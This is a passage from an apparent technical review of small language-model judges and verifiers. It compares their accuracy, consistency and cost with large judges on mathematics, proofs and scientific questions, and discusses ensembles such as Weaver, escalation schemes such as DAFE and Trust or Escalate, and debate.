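The best 4-billion-parameter judges come within two points of the best 14-billion-parameter ones, while accuracy falls steeply in the smallest models. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but they tested no large judge on these questions. The averages also make the judges look somewhat better than they are. The two generators solved 95.5 and 82.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89 per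 cent on that set.

Reasoning helped more often on general questions than on mathematics. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested in both settings did better with the one-word verdict, often by 2 to 7 points. A judge that can see a reference answer has little to reason about in mathematics, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to switch from the right verdict to the wrong one. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4 to 94.6 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues suggest that applying common sense to such questions takes more than ten tokens. But the judges could see the correct option here too, so it isn't obvious why the comparison was so much harder.

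A judge that does well in mathematics may do badly elsewhere. With ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9 per cent on mathematics but 58.7 per cent on general reasoning, while the gap was around 10 points for Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3 models. The accuracy of some of the weaker judges also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling the judge to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8 to 76.6 per cent but changed Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1 points.

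### Cheap judges on olympiad proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compares small judges with large ones, which SLMJury does not. The test used 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, each graded by an expert from 0 to 7. Each judge was given the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof, and graded the proof on the same scale. A grade of 6 or more counted as a pass. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely a judge's ranking of the proofs matches the experts' ranking.

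| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail (%) | κ | Rank correlation | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0 | 0.66 | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5 | 0 | n/a | $0 |

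GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were no worse than either expensive model at judging pass or fail, within a margin of 5 points. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 87.5 per cent in the best of its four runs, and its average of 85.1 per cent was still level with Opus, which Grayzel could afford to run only once.

These judges are cheap, but they aren't small compared with the verifiers in earlier sections. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters. Gemma has 31 billion, and it was measurably worse than both expensive models. Grayzel prompted the judges without training them, so the results don't show what a small model could do after training.

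The cheap judges were also worse at ranking proofs by quality, which an arbiter needs to do when choosing the best of several plausible candidates. Grayzel recommends them for pass-or-fail decisions and a large judge where the grade itself matters. Even on pass or fail, the judges made different kinds of mistake. When Grayzel ran the cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, Gemma passed 95 per cent of the good ones, but the experts had failed 36 per cent of the proofs it passed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that figure was 18 per cent.

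### Taking the answer away

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much of a judge's accuracy comes from having a reference answer. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, asking, for example, for the median efficiency of a type of device, and computed the reference answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, and only 20.4 per cent were correct. The same three judges then graded these answers with and without the reference answers.

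| Judge | κ with reference | κ without | Wrong answers accepted with reference (%) | Wrong answers accepted without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 10.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 17.0 | 58.0 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the database less often, and the gap between large and small judges nearly tripled. With a reference, Opus agreed with the database 99.4 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 88.4 per cent, a gap of 11 points. Without one, the figures were 84.9 and 55.2, a gap of about 30. Rejecting everything would have scored 79.6 per cent, which is higher than Qwen3-14B's score without a reference.

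These error rates imply that an answer Opus accepts without a reference is correct about 62 per cent of the time. One that Qwen3-14B accepts is correct about 25 per cent of the time, hardly better than an answer picked at random. Both Qwen judges also gave first place to the worst of the six systems, a version that answered from memory and was right 4.2 per cent of the time.

The judges could not have worked out these answers by reasoning alone, because each may depend on hundreds of published measurements. Giving Opus up to eight relevant passages raised its κ only from 0.56 to 0.58. A judge without a reference has a better chance on mathematics problems, which don't depend on such measurements.

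### Checking proofs without a reference

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge olympiad proofs without reference solutions or marking schemes. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on three sets of human-graded proofs, including IMO-GradingBench. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

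Grayzel notes that cheap judges trailed by about 10 points here but closed the gap when they had a reference solution, which suggests that a reference helps with some of what weaker judges find hard. The two experiments used different measures, and Naik and colleagues counted only full marks as correct, but both tested GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap also grows quickly below this size. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that a prompted Qwen3-4B did little better than guessing on IMO-GradingBench.

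The open models erred mainly by accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the two large models. Both groups rejected good proofs at nearly the same rate. Naik and colleagues describe two common ways GPT-OSS-120B made this error. Sometimes it repeated the proof's faulty argument and accepted it. In other cases it flagged a step as unjustified, generated a justification, and passed the proof as if the writer had supplied it.

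Prompt wording could matter more than the judge's size. One prompt that required strict checking of each step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected many correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues therefore had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, search for better prompts. It found a set of 12. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of these prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the real error. One prompt makes use of the judge's habit of filling gaps by asking it to repair the proof and reject it if any repair is needed. Used alone, however, these prompts led the judge to reject as many as 37 per cent of the correct proofs. A second search found a combination of 12 calls that accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, level with the large models.

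This is good evidence that the open models can check proofs better than they do with an ordinary prompt. But the combination takes 12 calls per proof, and the search relied on human-graded examples. Naik and colleagues showed that the combination worked on other models and other sets of olympiad proofs, but not outside mathematics.

### Judges that approve almost everything

Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBoard*, tested smaller models on problems with short answers, again without a reference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidates for the MATH problems, and about half were wrong. The results for number theory show what overall accuracy can hide:

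| Judge | Accuracy on all answers (%) | Accuracy on wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.8 | 82.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 79.2 | 57.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 74.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.5 | 36.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 54.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1 | 3.2 |

Llama-3.2-3B caught about 3 per cent of the wrong answers, yet its overall accuracy was above 50 per cent because it approved nearly everything. Such a judge is useless as an arbiter, since it gives nearly every candidate the same verdict. Overall accuracy is more misleading when most candidates are right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma3-4B scored 81 per cent overall while catching only 7 per cent of the wrong answers.

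A model's age and family mattered as much as its size. Gemma3-4B beat Qwen2.5-72B, an older model 18 times as large, and Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-14B. Models better at solving MATH problems were generally also better at judging them.

### Is it size or reasoning that small judges lack?

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 *decision models*, which read the question and candidate answers once and return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, without writing any reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs of answers, their accuracy ranged from 66.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter Kev-4B to 84.6 per cent for the best model. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4 per cent without reasoning and 93.1 per cent with it.

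To separate the effects of size and reasoning, Subramanian also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a general model as large as Kev-4B. It scored 65.6 per cent when it answered at once and 84.0 per cent when it could first reason for up to 4,000 tokens. With reasoning, it matched a much stronger model that answered without reasoning. But when reasoning, it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B, and still scored about 9 points below GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

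A fast judge can look closer to a large one than it is if the test contains many easy judgments. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found Jev only 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra over 4,850 judgments, but the gap was concentrated in particular skills. According to Subramanian, an earlier release of Jev was 9 to 20 points behind the best judges on tasks that required it to verify correctness.

Subramanian then had GPT-5.6 write one short answer to each question and asked the decision models whether each candidate agreed with it. Kev-4B's score on JudgeBench rose from 66.6 to 88.0 per cent, and 11 of the 14 models scored above 90 per cent. When choosing among 16 candidates, the decision models picked a correct one 87.2 to 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent when GPT-5.6 reasoned about the candidates itself. With Jev as the judge, this method cost about a sixteenth as much.

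In this test, however, the reference was another candidate answer, from GPT-5.6, which the decision models treated as correct, rather than a known answer. They only had to match answers to it, a task that small models do well. If GPT-5.6 makes a mistake, the small judge will favour any candidate that makes the same mistake. For questions with a short answer, a user could take GPT-5.6's answer and skip the selection.

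### What training adds

Developers have trained small judges to close the gap with large ones. In early results, judges such as JudgeLM and Prometheus came close to GPT-4 or beat it on their own tests. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) then tried four of these judges on one another's tests in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. JudgeLM-7B scored 82.4 per cent on its own test, close to GPT-4's 84.2, but only 68.2 on the test for another judge, PandaLM, where GPT-4 scored 75.8.

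The judges did much worse on pairs designed to mislead them, in which the wrong answer was longer or more polished. GPT-4 chose correctly 64 to 77 per cent of the time on the four sets of these pairs, while the trained judges scored between 17 and 47 per cent, below chance. The trained judges had also largely lost the ability to follow new instructions. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their old output format.

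Huang and colleagues argue that the training turned general language models into narrow classifiers. To support this, they used the same data to train DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that does not generate text, to output only a verdict. It scored 81.3 per cent on JudgeLM's test, about a point below JudgeLM. So a model that cannot write an argument could learn most of what JudgeLM had learned.

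Later training methods address these faults. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used about 16,000 examples to train a judge in three stages. The model first learns to apply written criteria. It then learns to prefer sound judgments to ones swayed by an answer's length, format or position. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for consistent verdicts whether it scores answers singly or compares them.

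| Judge | PandaLM test, human labels (%) | JudgeLM test, GPT-4 labels (%) | FairJudge's own test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairJudge-2B | 71.5 | 71.2 | 62.2 |
| FairJudge-4B | 69.3 | 75.1 | 67.7 |
| FairJudge-8B | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |
| The 8B model before training | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 66.8 | 78.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 72.8 | 79.6 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B, prompted | 64.8 | 72.0 | 56.0 |

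The 8-billion-parameter version improved on its starting model on all three tests and beat Qwen2.5-72B on two. The smaller versions were less impressive, and the 2-billion-parameter one did better than the 4-billion one on the human labels, so differences of a couple of points may be noise. The large models in the table date from 2024. On the PandaLM test, FairJudge-8B roughly matched a large judge of late 2023, scoring 76.8 per cent against the 75.8 that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

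JudgeLM's scores also show that agreeing with a large model is different from agreeing with people. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts. It scored about the same as FairJudge-8B when GPT-4 supplied the labels, but 10 points lower when people supplied them.

*JudgePanel* (2026) reports that even large specialised judges did not consistently outperform general models, and that most of them favoured answers in a particular position. The paper's own compact judge ranked ahead of models five times its size. Accuracy also depends on how a judge is used. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to run code scored 87.7 per cent on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, when it compared the two answers directly. A version trained to score each answer separately reached 76.6 per cent.

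### Trained judges against reward models

The tests so far mostly ask a judge about one answer or one pair. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, measured whether judges improve a generator's final answers. They tested ten trained judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with eight generators on mathematics, programming and instruction following. The judge chose among ten complete responses in one task, called reranking, and guided a beam search in another. The score for both was

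$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where p_greedy is the accuracy of the generator's single answer at temperature zero, p_oracle that of perfect selection, and p_judge that of the judge's choices. If these are 60, 80 and 63 per cent, h is 0.15, meaning that the judge achieved 15 per cent of the possible gain. A negative score means that the judge made the results worse.

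| Chooser | Reranking | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Best ORM | 0.113 | n/a |
| Qwen team's 7B PRM | n/a | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

In reranking, the best 70-billion-parameter judges beat the best ORM, while the 8-billion-parameter ones added almost nothing. In beam search, the 7-billion-parameter PRM beat every judge, including those ten times its size. Unlike the judges, which were trained on complete solutions, the PRM was trained to score partial ones.

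The gap looks much smaller on some benchmarks than on others. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge trailed the 70-billion one by only 4 points on RewardBench, but its gain in reranking was less than a quarter as large. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. Style is less helpful when all the candidates come from the same generator, as they usually do in best-of-N.

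Small judges were least useful with large generators. In mathematics, a judge about a tenth the size of the generator did worse on average than taking the generator's temperature-zero answer, and no judge of any size reliably beat a majority vote. In programming, most judges made results worse. These judges date from 2024, before developers began training small models to reason at length about several candidates. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter selectors have since beaten a majority vote on answers from an 8-billion-parameter generator.

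### Judges that change their minds

Small and large judges differ more in consistency than in accuracy. Naik and colleagues asked each judge about the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The open models' verdicts agreed up to 25 percentage points less often than the large models' verdicts, while the gap in accuracy was 10 points.

Changing the order of two candidates also affects small judges more than large ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) compared 4-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4 on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as resolved if the judge preferred the same argument both times. On resolved pairs, the small judge agreed with people 78.5 per cent of the time and the large one 80.4 per cent. But the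 small judge left 33.5 per cent of pairs unresolved, compared with 10.7 per cent for the large one.

The similar accuracy on resolved pairs makes the small judge look better than it is. It chose the argument people preferred on 52 per cent of all pairs, and the large judge on 72 per cent. If a coin toss settled the unresolved pairs, the totals would be about 69 and 77 per cent, a gap of 8 points compared with 2 on resolved pairs alone. The two judges also resolved different pairs, and the small one probably left more of the hard ones unresolved.

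Some inconsistency is reasonable. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that it comes mostly from pairs of answers that are similar in quality, where people disagree too, and that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on these. The larger Gemma judge fits this description well, as it reversed its preference on 16.6 per cent of the closest pairs but only 2.6 per cent of the clearest, where people had a strong preference. The smaller judge still reversed its preference on 22.7 per cent of the clearest pairs.

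A larger judge can be less decisive than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges checked 300 claims against fixed evidence and could answer that there wasn't enough information. A 27-billion-parameter judge gave this answer for 151 claims, and a 9-billion-parameter judge gave it for 93. Giving this answer more often made the larger judge less accurate on the 105 claims that the evidence supported. It was right about 44 of them, while the smaller judge was right about 72.

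Running each comparison in both orders reveals the pairs on which a small arbiter's verdict changes with the order, but it takes twice the compute. The developer then needs another way to settle those pairs, which would have been a third of the total for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma judge.

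## Does it help to combine verifiers or pass hard cases upward?

A developer who does not trust any single small judge can combine the verdicts of several verifiers, or let a small judge decide the easy cases and send the rest to a stronger one. Combining helps most when the verifiers make different mistakes, and escalation helps only if the small judge has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong.

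### Weighing many weak verifiers

The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but a poor verifier then counts as much as a good one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which gives reliable verifiers more weight. It uses 33 reward models and LLM judges, whose individual accuracy at picking answers differed by up to 37.5 points.

Weaver first turns each score into a vote to accept or reject, because 0.8 from one model can mean something different from 0.8 from another. It then drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything, unless nearly all the candidates really are right or wrong. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that a candidate is correct given the votes v₁ to v_m:

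$$P(\text{correct} \mid v) = \frac{\pi \prod_k P(v_k \mid \text{correct})}{\pi \prod_k P(v_k \mid \text{correct}) + (1-\pi)\prod_k P(v_k \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Here π is the prior, the share of all candidates that are correct. Weaver returns the candidate with the highest probability.

Suppose 30 per cent of candidates are correct. Verifier A accepts 90 per cent of correct candidates and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Verifiers B and C are much weaker, each accepting 60 per cent of correct candidates and 50 per cent of wrong ones. If A accepts a candidate and B and C reject it, a simple majority vote rejects it. In the formula, the term for a correct candidate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432, and the term for a wrong one is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.035. The probability that the candidate is correct is therefore 0.0432/0.0782, or 55 per cent, so the weighted rule accepts it. A's vote counts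 for more because A is 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct candidate as a wrong one, while B and C reject correct candidates almost as often as wrong ones.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Measuring these acceptance rates directly would take many labelled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree with one another.

In the example, A accepts 41 per cent of all candidates and B accepts 53 per cent. If their votes were unrelated, both would accept the same candidate 21.7 per cent of the time. They actually do so 23.2 per cent of the time, an excess of 1.47 points, because each is more likely to accept a correct candidate. For B and C, the excess is only 0.21 points. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, the excess for verifiers i and j is

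$$\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j$$

where d is a verifier's acceptance rate for correct candidates minus its rate for wrong ones. The excess for A and B is seven times the excess for B and C, so A's d must be seven times C's. Once π is known, the three pairs give d = 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B and C. A's overall acceptance rate of 41 per cent then fixes its two rates at 90 and 20 per cent.

Weaver fits all the pairs at once by gradient descent. The agreement rates would be the same if every d changed sign, so the method relies on the assumption that most verifiers do better than chance.

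Weaver still needs a few labels to estimate π and to set the cut-offs that turn scores into votes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues took them from about 1 per cent of the test questions, which was usually five to ten questions. In one experiment, average accuracy rose from 84.5 to 87.5 per cent when they estimated π from 5 per cent of the questions instead of 1 per cent. They also used labelled training questions beforehand to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance.

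### What Weaver gained

The main test used 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | MATH | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
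| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver reduced the generation-verification gap from 19.7 points under majority voting to 4.2 points. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than the 86.7 per cent that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored with one answer. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, Weaver raised accuracy from 57.2 per cent with voting to 70.0 per cent. Most of the gap remained, however, because pass@100 was 97.4 per cent.

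The table exaggerates the benefit of the weights. Its plain average uses only the ten reward models ranked highest on RewardBench, and a high rank did not guarantee that a model would choose well on these tests. Elsewhere in the paper, an unweighted ensemble averages 85.3 per cent on the same four tests, within 3 points of Weaver. Most of the improvement over voting therefore seems to come from using many verifiers. The weights helped most on GPQA Diamond, where they added 7 points.

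Combining several models also worked better than using one model with several prompts. On three of the tests, the best reward model averaged 78.2 per cent. Scoring each candidate with that model under five prompts gave 77.0 per cent, while combining the five best reward models gave 82.3. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the correct answers to pick these models, so a developer without labels should expect lower scores.

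### One small model in place of 33

Running more than 30 verifiers on every candidate takes far more compute than most developers could justify. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's probabilities. It reads a question and one candidate together and outputs a score, so it is a small ORM trained on labels from other verifiers.

The small model kept about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy, but only after training on 80 per cent of each benchmark and being tested on the rest:

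| Share of the benchmark used for training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4 |
| 20% | 75.3 |
| 50% | 81.5 |
| 80% | 86.0 |

With 5 per cent, it did no better than taking the first candidate. The full Weaver system must first score all the training candidates, so the small model saves compute only if the developer expects many more questions of the same kind. The results do not show whether the small model works on other kinds of question.

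The paper's compute figures also seem to conflict. It reports that checking 100 candidates takes 35.35 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations) with Weaver and 1.01 with the small model, and describes this as a reduction of 99.97 per cent. Those counts give a reduction of 97.1 per cent, or a factor of 35, whereas 99.97 per cent would be a factor of more than 3,000. The discrepancy may arise because the 1.01 includes generating the candidates. The paper also reports that the small model adds only 0.57 per cent to the compute used for generation, and that the reduction for generation and verification together is 97.3 per cent. If the 1.01 does include generation, the small model makes verification take thousands of times less compute but reduces the total by a factor of only about 35.

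### When verifiers share mistakes

Weaver's formula multiplies the verifiers' probabilities, which is valid only if the verifiers are *conditionally independent*. Among wrong candidates, for example, verifier B must be no more likely to accept one that verifier A accepted than one that A rejected. Real verifiers often violate this assumption because many start from the same base models or learn from similar data.

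Suppose the developer in the example adds verifier D, a copy of A. D also accepts the candidate, and the formula raises the estimated probability of correctness from 55 to 85 per cent. D adds no new information, so the true probability is still 55 per cent. Copies also agree with each other unusually often, which makes Weaver overestimate how reliable they are.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that their verifiers' scores had an average correlation of about 0.03. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because verifiers that could all recognise correct answers would have correlated scores even if their mistakes were unrelated. The correlation therefore has to be measured separately among correct and wrong candidates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also note that each added verifier helps less, partly because verifiers share biases on hard questions. Goel and colleagues (2025)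 argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that similarity between capable models makes them worse at checking one another.

The SLMJury experiments show how much shared mistakes can limit the benefit of combining judges. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best small judges. The best jury reached 89.61 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.55 for its best member, Phi-4. If its three judges had made mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 97 per cent of the time. The software that marked the judges' verdicts may have caused some of the shared mistakes, but the judges clearly tended to fail on the same answers.

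Laddha and colleagues explain this with a standard formula. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the share of judges that are wrong on a question has variance

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), tripling the number of judges cuts the variance to a third. With ρ = 0.5, three judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would, and adding more judges can never reduce it more than two independent judges would.

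Debate lowered the judges' scores in experiments by Laddha and colleagues. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04 per cent, compared with 87.81 for one copy working alone. Three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.69 points lower than one, and the best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had been right. These judges could also see the reference answer, so debate had little to uncover. Debate may be more useful for open-ended work, where earlier researchers have reported gains.

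### Strict and lenient panels

Even when a panel is no more accurate than its best member, changing its voting rule changes which mistakes it makes. Grayzel combined the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, of which human experts had passed 341. Grayzel's reported rates imply these counts:

| Rule | Good proofs passed, of 341 | Flawed proofs passed, of 659 | Agreement with experts (%) |
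|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 277 | 63 | 87.3 |
| At least two of three pass | 311 | 107 | 86.3 |
| All three pass | 265 | 45 | 87.9 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority rejects 62 more flawed proofs but also 46 more good ones. *Precision* (the share of passed proofs that are good) rises from 74 to 86 per cent, while *recall* (the share of good proofs that pass) falls from 91 to 78 per cent. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would beat the other rules on 600 proofs set aside to test this. It only tied with them on overall agreement, but its precision was still higher there and on a second benchmark.

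Precision usually matters more for an arbiter choosing among many candidates. If only one proof in 20 is good and the system returns the first one the panel passes, then at these rates it is right about 23 per cent of the time with a majority rule and 37 per cent with unanimity. However, requiring unanimity means the system has to draw more candidates before one passes. If there are only a few candidates and most are good, the majority rule is less likely to reject them all.

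Requiring unanimity also made the results more consistent. Over four runs on a smaller sample, the unanimous verdicts' agreement with the experts varied by about 0.9 points, compared with more than 2 points for the less stable single judges.

### Letting a small judge defer

Running every judge on every case wastes compute when most cases are easy. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) starts with two judges, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and calls a third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only when the first two disagree. The verdict always matches a majority vote of all three, because the third judge cannot outvote two that agree.

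This panel did improve on its members. The judges marked answers to factual questions with the reference answer in view, and κ measured their agreement with the majority verdict of human judges. DAFE had a higher κ than any single judge in all 16 combinations of four generators and four question sets. On Llama's answers to the Natural Questions set, for example, κ rose from 0.83 for the best single judge to 0.93. DAFE's judges may have shared fewer mistakes than those in the best SLMJury jury, because they came from three developers, while two of the three SLMJury judges were versions of Phi-4.

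A single judge can also escalate when its own confidence is low. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, arrange judges from cheapest to strongest. Each one either decides or passes the case on, and if the last is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. They choose each judge's confidence cut-off λ so that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

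where α is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate. To find λ, they test the judge on a small set of cases that people have already decided. They begin with a very strict cut-off and relax it step by step, each time calculating how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. They stop before that upper limit exceeds α. The upper limit allows for luck in the sample, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is also the user's choice. Suppose α and δ are both 10 per cent and the judge is confident in 100 of the test cases. Five disagreements with people would be acceptable, but six would not.

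The cut-off is of little use if the judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo assigned far too high a probability to its verdicts, with an average calibration error of 0.217 on one test. Jung and colleagues reduced this to 0.095 by asking the model each question five times, each time after showing it examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. Examples with random labels reduced the error to 0.113, so most of the benefit came from varying the examples.

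When the target was 90 per cent agreement on pairs of summaries, the system met it in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 trials. Always accepting GPT-4 Turbo's verdict never met it. But the system decided only 55.7 per cent of the cases, and it passed more than two-fifths of those to GPT-4 Turbo. It decided 77.9 per cent of cases when the target was 80 per cent, and only 28.9 per cent when the target was 95 per cent.

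The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, not correctness. A developer could set the cut-offs with answer-key labels instead, but would have to redo this when the questions or the generator change, because the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the test cases. The guarantee is also an average over all the decided cases, so the system could be wrong much more often on one type of question. An arbiter that must return an answer still needs a way to settle the undecided cases, which are probably the hardest.

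### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Escalating only when two judges disagree has a more basic weakness. If both make the same mistake, the case never reaches the third judge, however accurate that judge is.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, measured a similar problem with sampled answers instead of judges. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 300 questions that required combining several facts. One method took a majority vote over three samples, and the other held a debate between two copies of the model. They then compared the results according to how far the three samples had agreed:

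| The three sampled answers | Questions | Vote wrong, debate right | Vote right, debate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate would have corrected the vote on 47 questions. The vote was unanimous and wrong on only 17 of these, or 36 per cent. The paper's abstract puts the share at 66 per cent, but its results show that this figure includes the two-to-one splits. For the other model tested, Ministral 3 8B, the vote was unanimous and wrong on 5 of 27.

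The corrected figure is still a serious problem for escalation. Debate seldom did harm when all three answers differed, but the cases where it helped were spread almost evenly across the three groups, so disagreement did not show which cases needed debate. Llama's accuracy rose from 43.7 per cent when it always debated to 45.0 per cent when it debated only if all three answers differed. Perfect choices between voting and debate would have reached 56.0 per cent. Ministral gained 1.7 points, and neither gain was statistically significant.

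Hu and colleagues also tried to find the unanimous mistakes by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asking it to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including 66 that had been right. The wording may have pushed it towards changing, but because the result was the same every time, this test can't be used to choose which cases to escalate.

Judges from different developers probably share fewer mistakes than three samples from one small model, so DAFE may miss fewer cases. A developer can estimate how many it misses by also sending a random sample of the undisputed cases to the stronger judge.

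### Judges that avoid saying "undecided"

Another way to find hard cases is to let the judge mark them as undecided. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges use that option. The judges checked claims against supplied evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labelled as conflicting, a panel of three judges still answered "supported" or "refuted" 18.7 per cent of the time. Four newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did so on 21.3 to 48.0 per cent of the claims.

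The instructions had strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, with three worked examples. When Xu replaced them with a neutral description of the four options, the newer judges picked a side on 59 to 64 per cent of the claims. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not validate independently. But when Xu asked the judges separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side.

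The panel made the same mistake on 6 of the 35 claims labelled as having insufficient evidence. Judges do not always avoid an undecided verdict, though. The 27-billion-parameter fact-checker described earlier chose "not enough information" too often. A developer therefore has to measure how a particular judge uses this verdict before relying on it to trigger escalation.

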